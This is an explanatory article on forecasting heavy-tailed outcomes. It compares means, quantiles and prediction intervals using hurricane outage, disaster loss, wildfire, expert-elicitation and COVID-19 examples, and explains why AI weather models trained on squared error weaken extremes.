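# Quantile and interval forecasts for heavy-tailed outcomes in emergency planning

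## What do a mean, a quantile and an interval say about a heavy-tailed outcome?

A quantile forecast gives the value that an outcome will stay below with a stated probability. An interval forecast gives two such values, one low and one high, meant to bracket the outcome. Both differ from a point forecast, which gives a single number. The difference matters most when the outcome is heavy-tailed, meaning its extreme values are so large and frequent that a few events dominate the total. Disaster losses, wildfire costs and storm outages are all heavy-tailed, and the forecasting of hurricane power outages is the best-documented case.

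An emergency manager with a hurricane two days offshore needs to know how many customers in the county will lose power to decide how many repair crews and generators to request. Coleman, Kaufeld and colleagues (2019) studied this question in *Locally Optimized Random Forests*, using records of 17 hurricanes and tropical storms from 2011 to 2017. They had 5,015 observations, each for one county in one storm, and 75 predictors such as wind speed, gust duration, tree species, soil moisture and population density. Their outcome was the highest outage count that a county sustained over eight consecutive quarter-hourly readings.

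### The conditional distribution

The outcome varies even when the predictors are fixed. One county can have 3,000 customers without power while another with the same wind, trees and population has 40,000, depending on which limbs fall on which lines. The conditional distribution gives the probability of each possible outcome given the predictors, and the numbers a forecaster reports are summaries of it.

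The conditional mean is the average outcome among cases with the same predictors. The conditional quantile is the value that the outcome stays below with a stated probability, again given the predictors. Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025), in *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, write the quantile at level τ as

Q(τ) = inf{ y : F(y) ≥ τ },

the smallest value y at which the cumulative probability F(y) reaches τ. The median is the quantile at level 0.5, and the 90th percentile is the quantile at level 0.9.

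The quantile at a given level can also be defined, equivalently, as the forecast with the smallest expected penalty when forecasts that are too low and too high are penalized in the right proportion. Debrauwer, Gijbels and Herrmann (2024) start from this definition in *Generalized extremiles and risk measures of distorted random variables*. At level 0.9, the penalty is 0.9 for every customer by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for every customer by which it falls short, so the best forecast is a high one. Forecasters call this penalty the pinball loss.

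### The county example

Take a county whose outages, given everything that forecasters know before landfall, are lognormal with a median of 10,000 customers and a log standard deviation of 1.2. Lognormal means that the (natural) logarithm of the outcome follows the familiar bell curve. Call this the county example. Its numbers are invented, but they follow from two short formulas. With σ for the log standard deviation, and z for the matching quantile of the standard bell curve (1.28 at level 0.9),

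mean = median × exp(σ²/2) = 10,000 × exp(0.72) ≈ 20,500

quantile = median × exp(σz), which at level 0.9 is about 46,500.

| Summary | Customers without power | Chance of a worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2,150 | 90% |
| Median | 10,000 | 50% |
| Mean | 20,500 | 27% |
| 90th percentile | 46,500 | 10% |
| 99th percentile | 163,000 | 1% |

The mean is twice the median, and only 27% of outcomes exceed it. It is this high because of rare, severe cases. The worst 5% of outcomes contribute a third of the expected total, while the mildest half contribute less than 12%. A manager who treats the mean of 20,500 as the likely outcome will usually prepare for too much, but on the worst 10% of nights will have prepared for less than half of what happens.

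The 10th and 90th percentiles together make an 80% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome itself with a stated probability. Here it runs from 2,150 to 46,500 customers, an interval width of about 44,000. A confidence interval for the mean measures how precisely the average has been estimated. With 400 past cases exactly like this one, the usual 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from about 16,900 to 24,200, and only one outcome in ten would fall inside it. More data would shrink the confidence interval towards a point, but the prediction interval would stay as wide as before, because the variation in tree damage does not depend on the size of the dataset.

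Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside their prediction intervals, and for 80% intervals it should be near 80%. Coverage means little without the width of the intervals, because an interval from zero to every customer in the county always contains the outcome but is useless to the manager.

Point forecasts can be scored by mean absolute error, which is the average size of the misses, or by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. Squaring lets one enormous miss outweigh many small ones, so the two measures can rank forecasts differently when the outcome is heavy-tailed. In the county example, always forecasting the median gives a mean absolute error of about 15,800 and a root mean squared error of about 38,300. Always forecasting the mean gives about 18,600 and 36,900, which is worse on the first measure but better on the second.

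### Lognormal and power-law tails

In *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a textbook for actuaries, a heavier tail means higher probabilities for larger values, and heaviness can be relative (one distribution against another) or absolute (a matter of meeting certain mathematical conditions). Two families of distribution come up again and again for disasters. One is the lognormal. The other is the power law, or Pareto distribution, for which the chance of exceeding x is

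P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^α for x above some minimum x_min.

A smaller tail exponent α means a heavier tail. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) uses α for the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one, so an α of 2.3 in its tables is a tail exponent of 1.3.

Under a power law, each doubling of x cuts the chance of exceeding it by the same factor, however large x already is. Under a lognormal, that factor grows as x grows. Suppose a power law with α = 1.3 and the lognormal from the county example both give a 10% chance of more than 46,500 outages. The chance of more than twice that many is 3.2% under the lognormal and 4.1% under the power law, a difference that few datasets could reveal. The chance of more than eight times that many is 0.13% under the lognormal and 0.67% under the power law, a fivefold gap.

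A power law also has an infinite variance if its tail exponent α is 2 or less, and an infinite mean if α is 1 or less. Real outages are finite because a grid has a limited number of lines. Ahmad and Dobson (2026) address this limit in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, using six years of records from a utility in the northeastern United States. They grouped overlapping line outages into events and found a tail exponent of 1.3 among the 558 events with ten or more outages, the largest of which had 1,540. They then capped the distribution at 5,000 outages, their rough guess at the size of a blackout of the entire system. The capped distribution's standard deviation was still about three times its mean.

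In practice, averages of heavy-tailed data take very long to settle. Ahmad and Dobson calculated that a resilience index built on raw event sizes would need 1,090 large events, almost twelve years of records, to bring its standard error down to 10%. The same index built on logarithms needs 199 events, or about two years, because taking logarithms turns a power-law tail into a light, roughly exponential one. Quantiles avoid the problem in another way because, as Debrauwer and colleagues point out, they exist for every random variable, whether or not the mean is finite.

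### Disaster records

Recorded disaster losses are concentrated in the same way, often more strongly than in the county example. Pacifici and colleagues studied 4,055 records of floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union from 1980 to 2023. The largest 5% of losses made up 64% of the total, and the smallest 75% only 7%. A single day in Germany in July 2021 cost about €35 billion. Their tail estimate corresponds to an α of about 2.5, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 6, so the mean is finite but the variance may not be.

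The exact share depends on what counts as an event. The European Environment Agency's *Economic losses from weather- and climate-related extremes in Europe* (2024), which also includes droughts and forest fires, gives 61% for the same years from the same underlying database. With the years to 2025 added, the agency puts the share at 63% and attributes 31% of all losses to the costliest 1% of events.

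*Parametric insurance for extreme risks* (2023) reports that the mean damage from floods worldwide is 15 times the median, compared with twice the median in the county example. If the worldwide damages were lognormal, only about 12% of floods would cause damage at or above the mean.

Power failures are heavy-tailed too. Clauset and colleagues examined 211 US blackouts between 1984 and 2002, which affected 254,000 customers on average and 7.5 million at most. They estimated a tail exponent of 1.3 ± 0.3, and Ahmad and Dobson later found the same value for line outages at one utility. When Ahmad and Dobson separated events by main cause, the 29 events due mostly to weather had an exponent of only 0.5, low enough for an infinite mean, though this estimate rests on few events. Outages are also concentrated by place. In *Hurricane-blackout-heatwave Compound Hazard Risk and Resilience in a Changing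 Climate* (2020), which simulates hurricanes striking Harris County, Texas, the largest 20% of local disruptions cause 72% of customer outages.

Fire records best illustrate the risk of relying on a single estimate of the tail exponent α. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a survey of published estimates, lists an α of about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, about 0.7 for some wind catastrophes and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses. The Alberta figure would mean that the average cost of a fire is infinite. But *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) analyzes the same kind of Alberta data, 10,915 costs from 1983 to 1995, and finds that the estimate depends on where the tail begins. For fires costing more than 25,000 Canadian dollars, α is 0.85. For the 142 fires costing more than 150,000 dollars, it is about 1.2, which implies a finite mean.

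The choice between a lognormal and a power law is also uncertain. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) finds that the two fit wildfire sizes in Angola about equally well, and that Canadian fires show a pure power-law tail only above about 12,000 hectares, where very few fires remain. Clauset and colleagues could not separate the two for the blackouts either. They found it "extremely difficult" in general, because the curves nearly coincide over realistic ranges. The choice hardly matters for a 90th percentile, but it matters a great deal for events larger than any on record.

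These records pool small storms with great ones, but an emergency manager already knows roughly how strong the coming storm is, so good predictors should remove part of the spread. For outages, the results so far are discouraging. When Coleman and colleagues forecast six storms held out of the training data, the upper end of their 80% intervals was typically 170 to 500 times the lower end, compared with 22 times in the county example. Even with such wide intervals, they covered only 37% of counties in Hurricane Irma.

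### The advice to use quantiles

In the same paper's literature review, Coleman and colleagues write that quantile methods may be preferable for forecasting outages, because outages are heavy-tailed and the averaging behind a conditional mean "can lead to severe over/under estimates of power outages". They make this point after describing a 2017 study by He and others, which drew prediction intervals for storm outages from a quantile regression forest, a random forest that keeps all the outcomes in its leaves and estimates quantiles from them. Coleman and colleagues add that practitioners probably care more about a prediction interval than a confidence interval, since a prediction interval can inform evacuations and preparations.

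The reasoning is sound, as the county example shows, but Coleman and colleagues did not test it. They could have, because their forests produced a conditional mean, a conditional median and an 80% interval. They published only one set of point errors per model and storm, and their experiments compare forests trained on reweighted data with ordinary ones. Their data would also have understated the problem, because they forecast the base-10 logarithm of the outage count to make its tail less heavy. In the county example, the mean of that logarithm is exactly 4, so a forecaster who averages on the log scale and converts back gets the median of 10,000 customers instead of the mean of 20,500.

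## Why can an average-based forecast be far too high or far too low?

Most forecasting models learn by minimizing squared error on past cases. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) reviews how forecasters score single-number forecasts and finds that squared error is the most widely used measure in academic work, ahead of absolute error and absolute percentage error. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the conditional mean, so a forecaster who chooses squared error is choosing to forecast the mean.

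Take cases that share the same predictors, and let their outcome Y have mean μ. The forecaster issues the number c for all of them. Write the error Y − c as (Y − μ) + (μ − c), square it, and average over the possible outcomes. The cross term, 2(μ − c) × E[Y − μ], is zero because deviations from a mean average out to zero. That leaves

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (μ − c)².

The expected squared error of a forecast c is the variance of the outcome plus (μ − c)², where μ is the mean. The variance doesn't depend on c, so the error is smallest when c = μ. A flexible model trained on squared error with enough data therefore predicts the conditional mean for every combination of predictors. With absolute error, the best forecast is the median. Raising c by one customer adds one unit of error for each outcome below c and removes one for each outcome above it, so the total stops falling when half the outcomes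 lie on each side.

A good model can score badly when its forecasts are optimal for one error measure but judged by another. In a comparison of infectious-disease forecasts in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018), a naive method beat the model-based forecasts, which were optimal only for squared error, on absolute error and absolute percentage error.

### One extreme county among twenty

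The proof holds for a distribution of any shape, even one with no outcomes near the mean. A regression tree, for example, uses yes-or-no questions about the predictors to sort past cases into small groups called leaves. Its forecast for a new case is the average outcome in the matching leaf. A random forest averages many such trees.

Suppose that a leaf of a regression tree holds 20 large counties with similar wind, trees and population. In each of 19 counties, 2,000 customers lost power. In the other, where a transmission line came down, 400,000 did. The leaf average is (19 × 2,000 + 400,000) / 20 = 21,900, which is about 11 times the number in each of the 19 counties and about one-eighteenth of the number in the other.

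A forecast of 21,900 is still the best single number by squared error, with a root mean squared error of 86,700 customers, against 89,000 for a forecast of 2,000. The extreme county accounts for 95% of the squared error, so minimizing that error pulls the forecast toward it. A forecast of 2,000 is almost twice as good by absolute error, with an average miss of 19,900 instead of 37,800. The forecast for the nineteen ordinary counties also depends on the one disaster. If 800,000 customers had lost power there, the forecast for all 20 counties would have been 41,900, and without that county it would have been 2,000. AI weather models trained on squared error underestimate extremes for the same reason.

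Using quantiles doesn't automatically solve this problem. In this leaf, 95% of counties had 2,000 outages, so the 90th percentile is also 2,000, and a manager who looked only at that number would see no sign of danger. The 99th percentile is 400,000. The leaf supports a forecast of a 95% chance of 2,000 outages and a 5% chance of 400,000, and any single number leaves out one of these outcomes.

### Why averages of heavy-tailed data settle slowly

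A leaf average also estimates, from a handful of cases, the mean that such counties would have over endlessly many storms. When the outcome has a finite variance, the typical error of an average of n cases shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many cases.

Under a power law with a tail exponent α between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the largest cases largely determine the error in the average. Among n cases, the largest is typically of order n^(1/α), since about one case in n exceeds that size. Its effect on the average is its size divided by n, so the typical error shrinks only like n^(1/α − 1). Halving the error takes 2^(α/(α − 1)) times the data.

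| Tail exponent α | Data needed to halve the typical error of an average |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 8 times |
| 1.3 | 20 times |
| 1.13 | about 410 times |
| 1 or below | no amount suffices |

Coleman and colleagues used 17 storms, which took seven years to accumulate. At that rate, collecting eight times as much data would take 56 years, and the twentyfold increase that the exponent of 1.3 for US blackouts would require would take 140 years. Most samples lack the rare events that contribute much of the mean, so the sample average tends to be too low. Occasionally a sample includes a catastrophe, and its average is far too high.

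When α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite, and the average of a sample keeps growing as data come in. With α = 0.5, ten times as many cases typically make the average ten times as large. Real disasters have a maximum size, which makes the mean finite but still hard to estimate. For example, *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) models epidemic deaths with a distribution that follows a power law at small and intermediate sizes and gives zero probability to death tolls above the world population. If α is 0.5, doubling the assumed maximum raises the mean by about 40%, so the estimate depends largely on a guess about the worst possible event.

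In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) propose a tail exponent α of 2.5 as a conservative limit, below which forecasters should give up on the mean. Cirillo repeats it in a section on the subject in the collective review *Forecasting* (2020). The limit is strict, since for a pure power law with α = 2.5, the average of just 80 cases has a standard error of 10%. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo also state that at α ≈ 1.13 an average needs 10^14 observations to match the gain in reliability that 30 observations bring for a bell curve. The scaling rule above gives about 3 million, if "gain" means the fall in typical error compared with a single observation. Hurricane records are far smaller than either number, so the practical conclusion still holds.

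### The log-scale trap

Forecasters often reduce the influence of extreme outcomes by training on the logarithm of the outcome. Converting the forecast back to the original units then gives the geometric mean, which for a lognormal outcome equals the median. In the county example, the median is 10,000 customers, while the mean is 20,500.

That may be a good forecast for one county, but adding such forecasts together can give a total that is far too low. A state official who sums the forecasts for 100 such counties gets 1 million customers without power, while the expected total is 2.05 million. If the counties vary independently, the chance of a total as low as 1 million is well under 1%. Forecasting an expected total is one case where the mean is the right target, because means add up across counties and medians do not.

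If the outcome is lognormal, multiplying the converted forecast by exp(σ²/2) corrects it, where σ is the log standard deviation. In the county example, the true σ is 1.2 and the factor is 2.05. The factor depends heavily on σ. An estimate of 1.0 would give 1.65, and an estimate of 1.4 would give 2.66.

When an outcome follows a power law, it may be impossible to turn a log-scale forecast into a forecast of the average. Taleb and his co-authors consider a quantity X = e^r whose growth r follows an exponential distribution with rate λ. The chance that X exceeds x is the chance that r exceeds ln x, which is e^(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ), so X follows a power law with tail exponent λ. In their simulation, λ is one half. A million draws of r make a well-behaved histogram with a mean of about 2, but X has no finite mean, and a single draw dominates its sample. A forecaster could predict r very well and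 still be unable to forecast the average of X.

Quantiles can be converted to a logarithmic scale and back without distortion. If 90% of outcomes are below 46,500, then 90% of their base-10 logarithms are below log 46,500 ≈ 4.67, and converting 4.67 back returns 46,500. The same holds for any transformation that keeps outcomes in the same order. A model can therefore learn quantiles on whichever scale is convenient. But the converted values can't be added to get the quantile of a total, so the sum of 100 counties' 90th percentiles is generally not the 90th percentile of the state total.

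### Containment times of California fires

*Predicting the Containment Time of California Wildfires Using Machine Learning* (Bhardwaj, 2025) illustrates both problems. Its data cover about 15,500 fires with recorded alarm and containment dates. The mean time to containment was 5.8 days, but the median was 0 (contained the same day), three quarters of fires took 2 days or less, and the longest took 638 days. Bhardwaj trained three models on 12,804 fires from before 2018 and tested them on 2,742 fires from 2018 to 2025.

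| Model | Mean absolute error (days) | Root mean squared error (days) | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 6.5 | 22.4 | 21% |
| Random forest | 6.6 | 22.6 | 19% |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 7.1 | 23.7 | 11% |

All three systematically underestimated the duration of long fires, and the error grew with duration. The best model's root mean squared error was only about 11% lower than that of forecasting the test fires' own average every time. Bhardwaj reports no trivial baseline, but forecasting zero days for every fire in the whole dataset gives a mean absolute error of 5.8 days. An error of 6.5 days is therefore not clearly good, although the later fires may have been harder to forecast.

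Bhardwaj blames the heavy tail and the lack of day-by-day weather data. Another cause is that the models learned log(1 + days) and Bhardwaj converted their output back without a correction. The average of that logarithm across all fires is 0.699, which converts to 1.0 day. A model trained this way with no useful predictors would forecast one day for every fire, and its forecasts would add up to only 17% of the days the fires actually took. Useful predictors reduce this shortfall but don't eliminate it.

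However, the plot of errors against true duration is weaker evidence than it seems. Even perfect conditional means would be too low for the fires that turned out longest, just as 21,900 was too low for the county with 400,000 outages. A fairer check would be to group the fires by their forecast and compare each group's average duration with that forecast. The models also had an unrealistic advantage, because their inputs included the final burned area and the method used to map the fire's perimeter. An incident commander knows neither on the first day, and the mapping method was the strongest predictor in both tree-based models.

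### Averaging the forecasts of experts

Averaging people's forecasts causes similar trouble. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) argues that analysts should combine experts' probability distributions and never pool their single-number forecasts. The evidence is in an earlier conference paper, *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025), which covers 40 panels with 698 experts, who made 10,189 forecasts of 586 quantities whose true values later became known. Each expert gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Cooke measured each median's error as a percentage of the true value and plotted the running average of these errors. It never settled, because ever larger errors kept appearing. Averaging a panel's medians did barely better than picking one of its experts at random.

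Part of this comes from measuring error as a percentage of the true value, which gives huge numbers when the true value is close to zero. Such cases contribute much of the mean error of 23,221 (over two million percent) for the averaged medians. One forecast missed a very small true value by about eight orders of magnitude, which is enough to produce the whole figure. Cooke checked for this effect by dropping every quantity with a true value below 0.1, and the running average still climbed.

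*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared forecasts from 49 panels using the geometric mean of error ratios, which no single miss can dominate. By this measure, the average of the experts' medians was 1.46 times as far from the truth as the median of their pooled distributions, and 1.65 times as far as the median of a pool that gave more weight to experts with a good record. The paper reports these as reductions in error of 46% and 65%, but the ratios mean the errors were 32% and 39% smaller, which is still a large gain from asking each expert for two more numbers.

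In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. A few high guesses pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, while the medians of the pooled distributions were close to 200.

Cooke's claim that larger panels do worse is weaker. If the experts on a panel are interchangeable and their errors have a finite mean, adding one more cannot raise the expected absolute error of the average. So either the errors have no finite mean, or the large panels faced harder questions. Cooke compared different panels answering different questions, and the conference paper describes the correlations as not strong. Lobo and Yao (2025), in *Fat Tails in Human Judgment*, found less extreme tails in 73 datasets with over 169,000 estimates. The tails were heavier than a bell curve's, but mostly close to or somewhat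 lighter than a double exponential's, and they suggest using the midpoint between the group's mean and median. But every curve in the family they fitted has a finite mean, so their method could not have detected the kind of tail Cooke describes.

### The quarrel over COVID-19 forecasts

A dispute about point forecasts arose in June 2020, when the International Institute of Forecasters published opposing statements by Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes on extreme risk, and a group led by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis. Both thought that pandemic forecasting had failed. According to *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (International Journal of Forecasting, 2020), Ioannidis regarded the forecasts as necessary but unreliable, while Taleb thought the mistake was to base decisions on single values at all.

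Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo cited an analysis of 72 epidemics since 429 BC that put the tail exponent of the death toll below 1, which implies that the distribution has no finite mean. They argued that forecasters would therefore have been wrong even if their numbers had come true, and that policy should be based on the tail, just as the Dutch build dykes for extreme seas rather than average ones. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, called this a strawman because serious modelers summarize a skewed outcome with its full predictive distribution.

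Taleb's side is mathematically right about the mean but claims too much about other quantities. A median or a 90th percentile exists whatever the tail exponent, and each is a single number that a forecaster can estimate and check. Taleb and colleagues accept that the chance of exceeding a threshold can be forecast.

The exponent may not really be below 1. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) re-analyzes the same 72 epidemics and finds them compatible with a power law, but a truncated lognormal, which has a finite mean, explains them equally well. Ioannidis and his co-authors objected that the list holds only the most famous outbreaks. Taleb's side answered that a study of extremes leaves out small outbreaks on purpose, and that random subsets of 30 epidemics gave similar exponents. Outbreaks with a handful of deaths indeed have no bearing on the tail, but unrecorded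 epidemics above the study's threshold of 1,000 deaths could, and resampling the 72 known epidemics cannot reveal them. Ioannidis and his co-authors suspect there were thousands. If the true exponent were 1.2, and an epidemic's chance of being recorded rose 2.5-fold with each tenfold increase in deaths, the recorded epidemics would show an exponent of 0.8.

Adding thousands of small outbreaks makes disasters a smaller share of all events, but it doesn't change how frequent very large disasters are relative to large ones, so the tail exponent stays the same. Ioannidis and his co-authors get this wrong in the journal version of their paper, where they write that a heavy tail becomes less heavy once the middle of the distribution grows much larger.

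Taleb's critics have a stronger argument when they say that a forecast should use what is known about the current event, as outage forecasts use the strength of a coming storm. Taleb's side replies that the heavy tail remains no matter what people learn about the disease. Neither side measured how much better information narrows the spread of possible outcomes. For power outages, Coleman and colleagues got very wide intervals despite using many predictors, which favors Taleb's side.

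Ioannidis and his co-authors discuss failed COVID-19 forecasts at length, but the failures differ in kind. One model clearly missed, predicting over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, when 896 people died. New York's warning that it "might need up to 140,000 hospital beds" was the upper end of a range, issued before people changed their behavior, and 18,569 patients were in hospital on April 10. The statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) that upper bounds are by nature usually too high, and that Ioannidis himself estimated in April 2020 that fewer than 40,000 Americans would die that season. Taleb's side adds that a forecast which prompts people to act cannot fairly be judged by what happens afterwards. Storm forecasters have less of this problem, because repair crews shorten an outage but do not alter the wind that causes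 it.

COVID-19 forecasts often missed even when they gave ranges instead of single numbers. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluates 9.7 million forecasts by 24 teams, which routinely included prediction intervals. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, their 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts in April 2020 for ranges that had a 75% chance of containing the truth. The experts did better than the 2,086 laypeople in the same survey but still substantially underestimated the pandemic. These results support the second half of Gelman's claim that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard".

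### Can caution do without probabilities?

Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, also criticizes forecasters who score well on yes-or-no questions, because the chance of passing a threshold gives little idea of the damage beyond it. For a thin-tailed outcome, the cases beyond a high threshold average close to the threshold itself. Under a power law, they average α/(α − 1) times the threshold, or 4.3 times when α is 1.3. Quantile forecasts have the same weakness. In the county example, the outcomes beyond the 90th percentile (46,500 customers) average about 96,000. If they followed a power law with α = 1.3, they would average about 200,000, but the 90th percentile would not change.

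Taleb's side had called "superforecasting", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's program to select and train people who excel in forecasting tournaments, a masquerade. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the program never aimed to map the tails of distributions. They argue that extreme caution needs a rule for deciding which frightening stories deserve a response, because otherwise anyone with a worst-case scenario can veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Such a rule depends on a judgment of probability, whether stated or not. Ioannidis and his co-authors had made the same point, writing that there is no single worst case, only a centile, and that a planner must say whether to prepare for an event with a 0.1% or a 0.001% chance, and at what price.

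This objection holds. Taleb's side limits its precautionary rule to heavy-tailed processes that multiply, like contagion, and threaten a whole system. Deciding that a threat belongs in that class already involves judging how likely ruin is. The rule would not cover storm outages, because trees falling in one county do not make trees fall in the next. A manager who books crews for every conceivable storm will also run out of crews to hire.

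But Tetlock and his co-authors have not shown that anyone can supply the judgments a cautious planner needs. Their tournaments used questions whose answers had a 10% to 90% chance of being yes, and they concede that the benefit of their methods may fade towards zero as events become rarer. In their illustration, which uses hypothetical curves based on tournament results, superforecasters' advantage shrinks as planners try to catch more threats. To catch 84% of real threats, ordinary forecasters must accept false alarms in 67% of harmless cases and superforecasters in 50%. To catch 99%, the figures are 96% and 90%.

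## Why do AI weather models trained on squared error weaken extremes?

Outage forecasters have begun to use AI weather models. Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast Lead Time and the Timing of Crew Deployment*, predicted outages in 2,491 US counties from forecasts by Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Nvidia's FourCastNet. The median forecast wind was 0.915 of the value in a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. Small shortfalls matter because damage rises steeply with wind speed. If damage grew with the cube of wind speed, forecasting winds 10% too weak would cut the predicted damage by 27%.

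### Why the best forecast is a blur

GraphCast takes in two recent states of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later, on a grid with cells about 28 km wide. It then uses its own output as input, so 20 steps make a five-day forecast. Its developers trained it to minimize squared error against data from 1979 to 2017 in the ERA5 reanalysis.

The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the conditional mean at each grid point. Suppose a storm with winds 40 m/s above its surroundings will fill one of five neighboring cells, each equally likely. The mean in every cell is 8 m/s above the surroundings, so the best forecast under squared error is a wide patch of mild wind that resembles none of the possible storms. A few hours ahead, the storm's position is nearly certain and the mean is close to the storm itself. At longer lead times, small errors in the starting state grow,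 so the possible positions spread out and the mean flattens.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculate how much flattening is optimal. Let the real weather have a standard deviation of 1, and let the forecast have a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ with the real weather. The expected squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ,

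which is smallest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, the best forecast varies half as much as real weather and has an error of 0.75. A forecast with realistic variability has an error of 1, no better than forecasting the long-term average every day.

The same formula applies at each wavelength. Small features become unpredictable sooner than large ones, so a network trained on squared error weakens them most. Subich and colleagues tracked a coarser version of GraphCast during training and found that, at wavelengths near 400 km, the strength of the forecast features closely followed their correlation with reality. The full model's five-day forecasts lacked a quarter of the real energy at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, which is far larger than a hurricane's core.

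### The double penalty

Meteorologists call this problem the double penalty, and they met it decades ago when they scored physics-based forecasts by squared error. In the five-cell example, a forecast that puts the full storm in the wrong cell has a squared error of 40² = 1,600 in the cell the storm hit and another 1,600 in the cell where it was forecast, for a total of 3,200. A forecast with no storm has a total of only 1,600.

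A forecaster who picks one of the five cells at random is right a fifth of the time, so the expected squared error is 2,560. Spreading the storm evenly over the cells halves this to 1,280. The same ratio holds for any number of cells, because a random draw from the possible outcomes always has twice the expected squared error of their mean.

Larger storms must be displaced farther for this to matter. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives the penalty for a displaced wave of amplitude A as A²(1 − cos φ), where φ is the displacement as an angle and 360° is a full wavelength. The penalty for leaving the wave out is A²/2, so a wave displaced by more than a sixth of its wavelength scores worse than no wave. A 50 km error is a quarter of a wavelength for a thunderstorm system with a wavelength of 200 km, but it hardly matters for a planetary wave of 8,000 km.

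Smoothing is why AI models can forecast a hurricane's path well but its strength poorly. The air currents that steer the storm are thousands of kilometers wide, so smoothing preserves them. Five days ahead, GraphCast placed Hurricane Ian of 2022 within about 125 km of its true position but predicted a storm that was unrealistically weak.

### Weak storms in the training data

The training data are a separate cause of weak extremes. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) lists this first among the reasons global AI models predict intensity poorly. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would still forecast hurricanes that are too weak, at any lead time and with any loss function.

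Subich and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate the two causes. At each wavelength, squared error equals

(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − r),

where a and b are the strengths of the forecast and the real features and r is their correlation. Weakening the forecast reduces the second term. They replaced ab with the larger of a² and b², so that a forecast weaker than reality no longer gains anything there, and trained GraphCast further on the operational analyses of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). These are ECMWF's best estimates of the current weather, and they show stronger cyclones than ERA5.

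In a test on cyclones from June to September 2022, the original GraphCast forecast storms that were too weak, increasingly so at longer lead times. The retrained model kept them as strong as in the analyses and predicted their positions as accurately as the original did. Because the original had already trained on the same analyses, the improvement came from the new loss. But the analyses also showed weaker cyclones than observers recorded, and changing the loss cannot correct that. The retrained model's longer forecasts also contain too much variation at wavelengths below about 160 km.

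Random errors in the training data are a separate problem. When recorded inputs contain noise, the highest recorded values tend to be too high, so a model fitted to them learns too flat a relationship. If the noise has a quarter of the signal's variance, a fitted straight line has 80% of the true slope. Random errors in the outcome leave the average unchanged but widen the range of recorded outcomes. Better observations reduce both effects, but a sharper loss function does not.

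A correction applied after the forecast can recover some of the lost intensity. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models "dramatically underestimate intensity". A simple correction made ECMWF's own AI model competitive with the best operational forecasts of peak wind and central pressure from 12 hours to seven days ahead, including for storms that strengthened rapidly. The smoothed fields must therefore still contain much of the information about a storm's strength.

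### Tests on record-breaking weather

Zhang and others (2026) tested whether AI models can forecast weather beyond the historical record. They took local records of heat, cold and wind from 1979 to 2017 and looked at later events that broke them, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond the record*. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins. Zhang and others took this as a sign that AI models have a structural limit in extrapolating.

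That conclusion goes too far, because a perfect conditional mean would fail the same test. Suppose that, given everything known beforehand, a day's temperature follows a bell curve around 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and that the local record is 40 °C. The best forecast by squared error is 38 °C. This forecast is about 3 degrees too low on average on the 16% of such days that break the record, and nearly 5 degrees too low on average on days above 42 °C.

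HRES has an advantage in such a test because it is a single simulation, which can overshoot. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that on days of record heat in 2022, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's own ensemble in more than 80% of cases. An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same period that differ slightly in starting conditions or physics.

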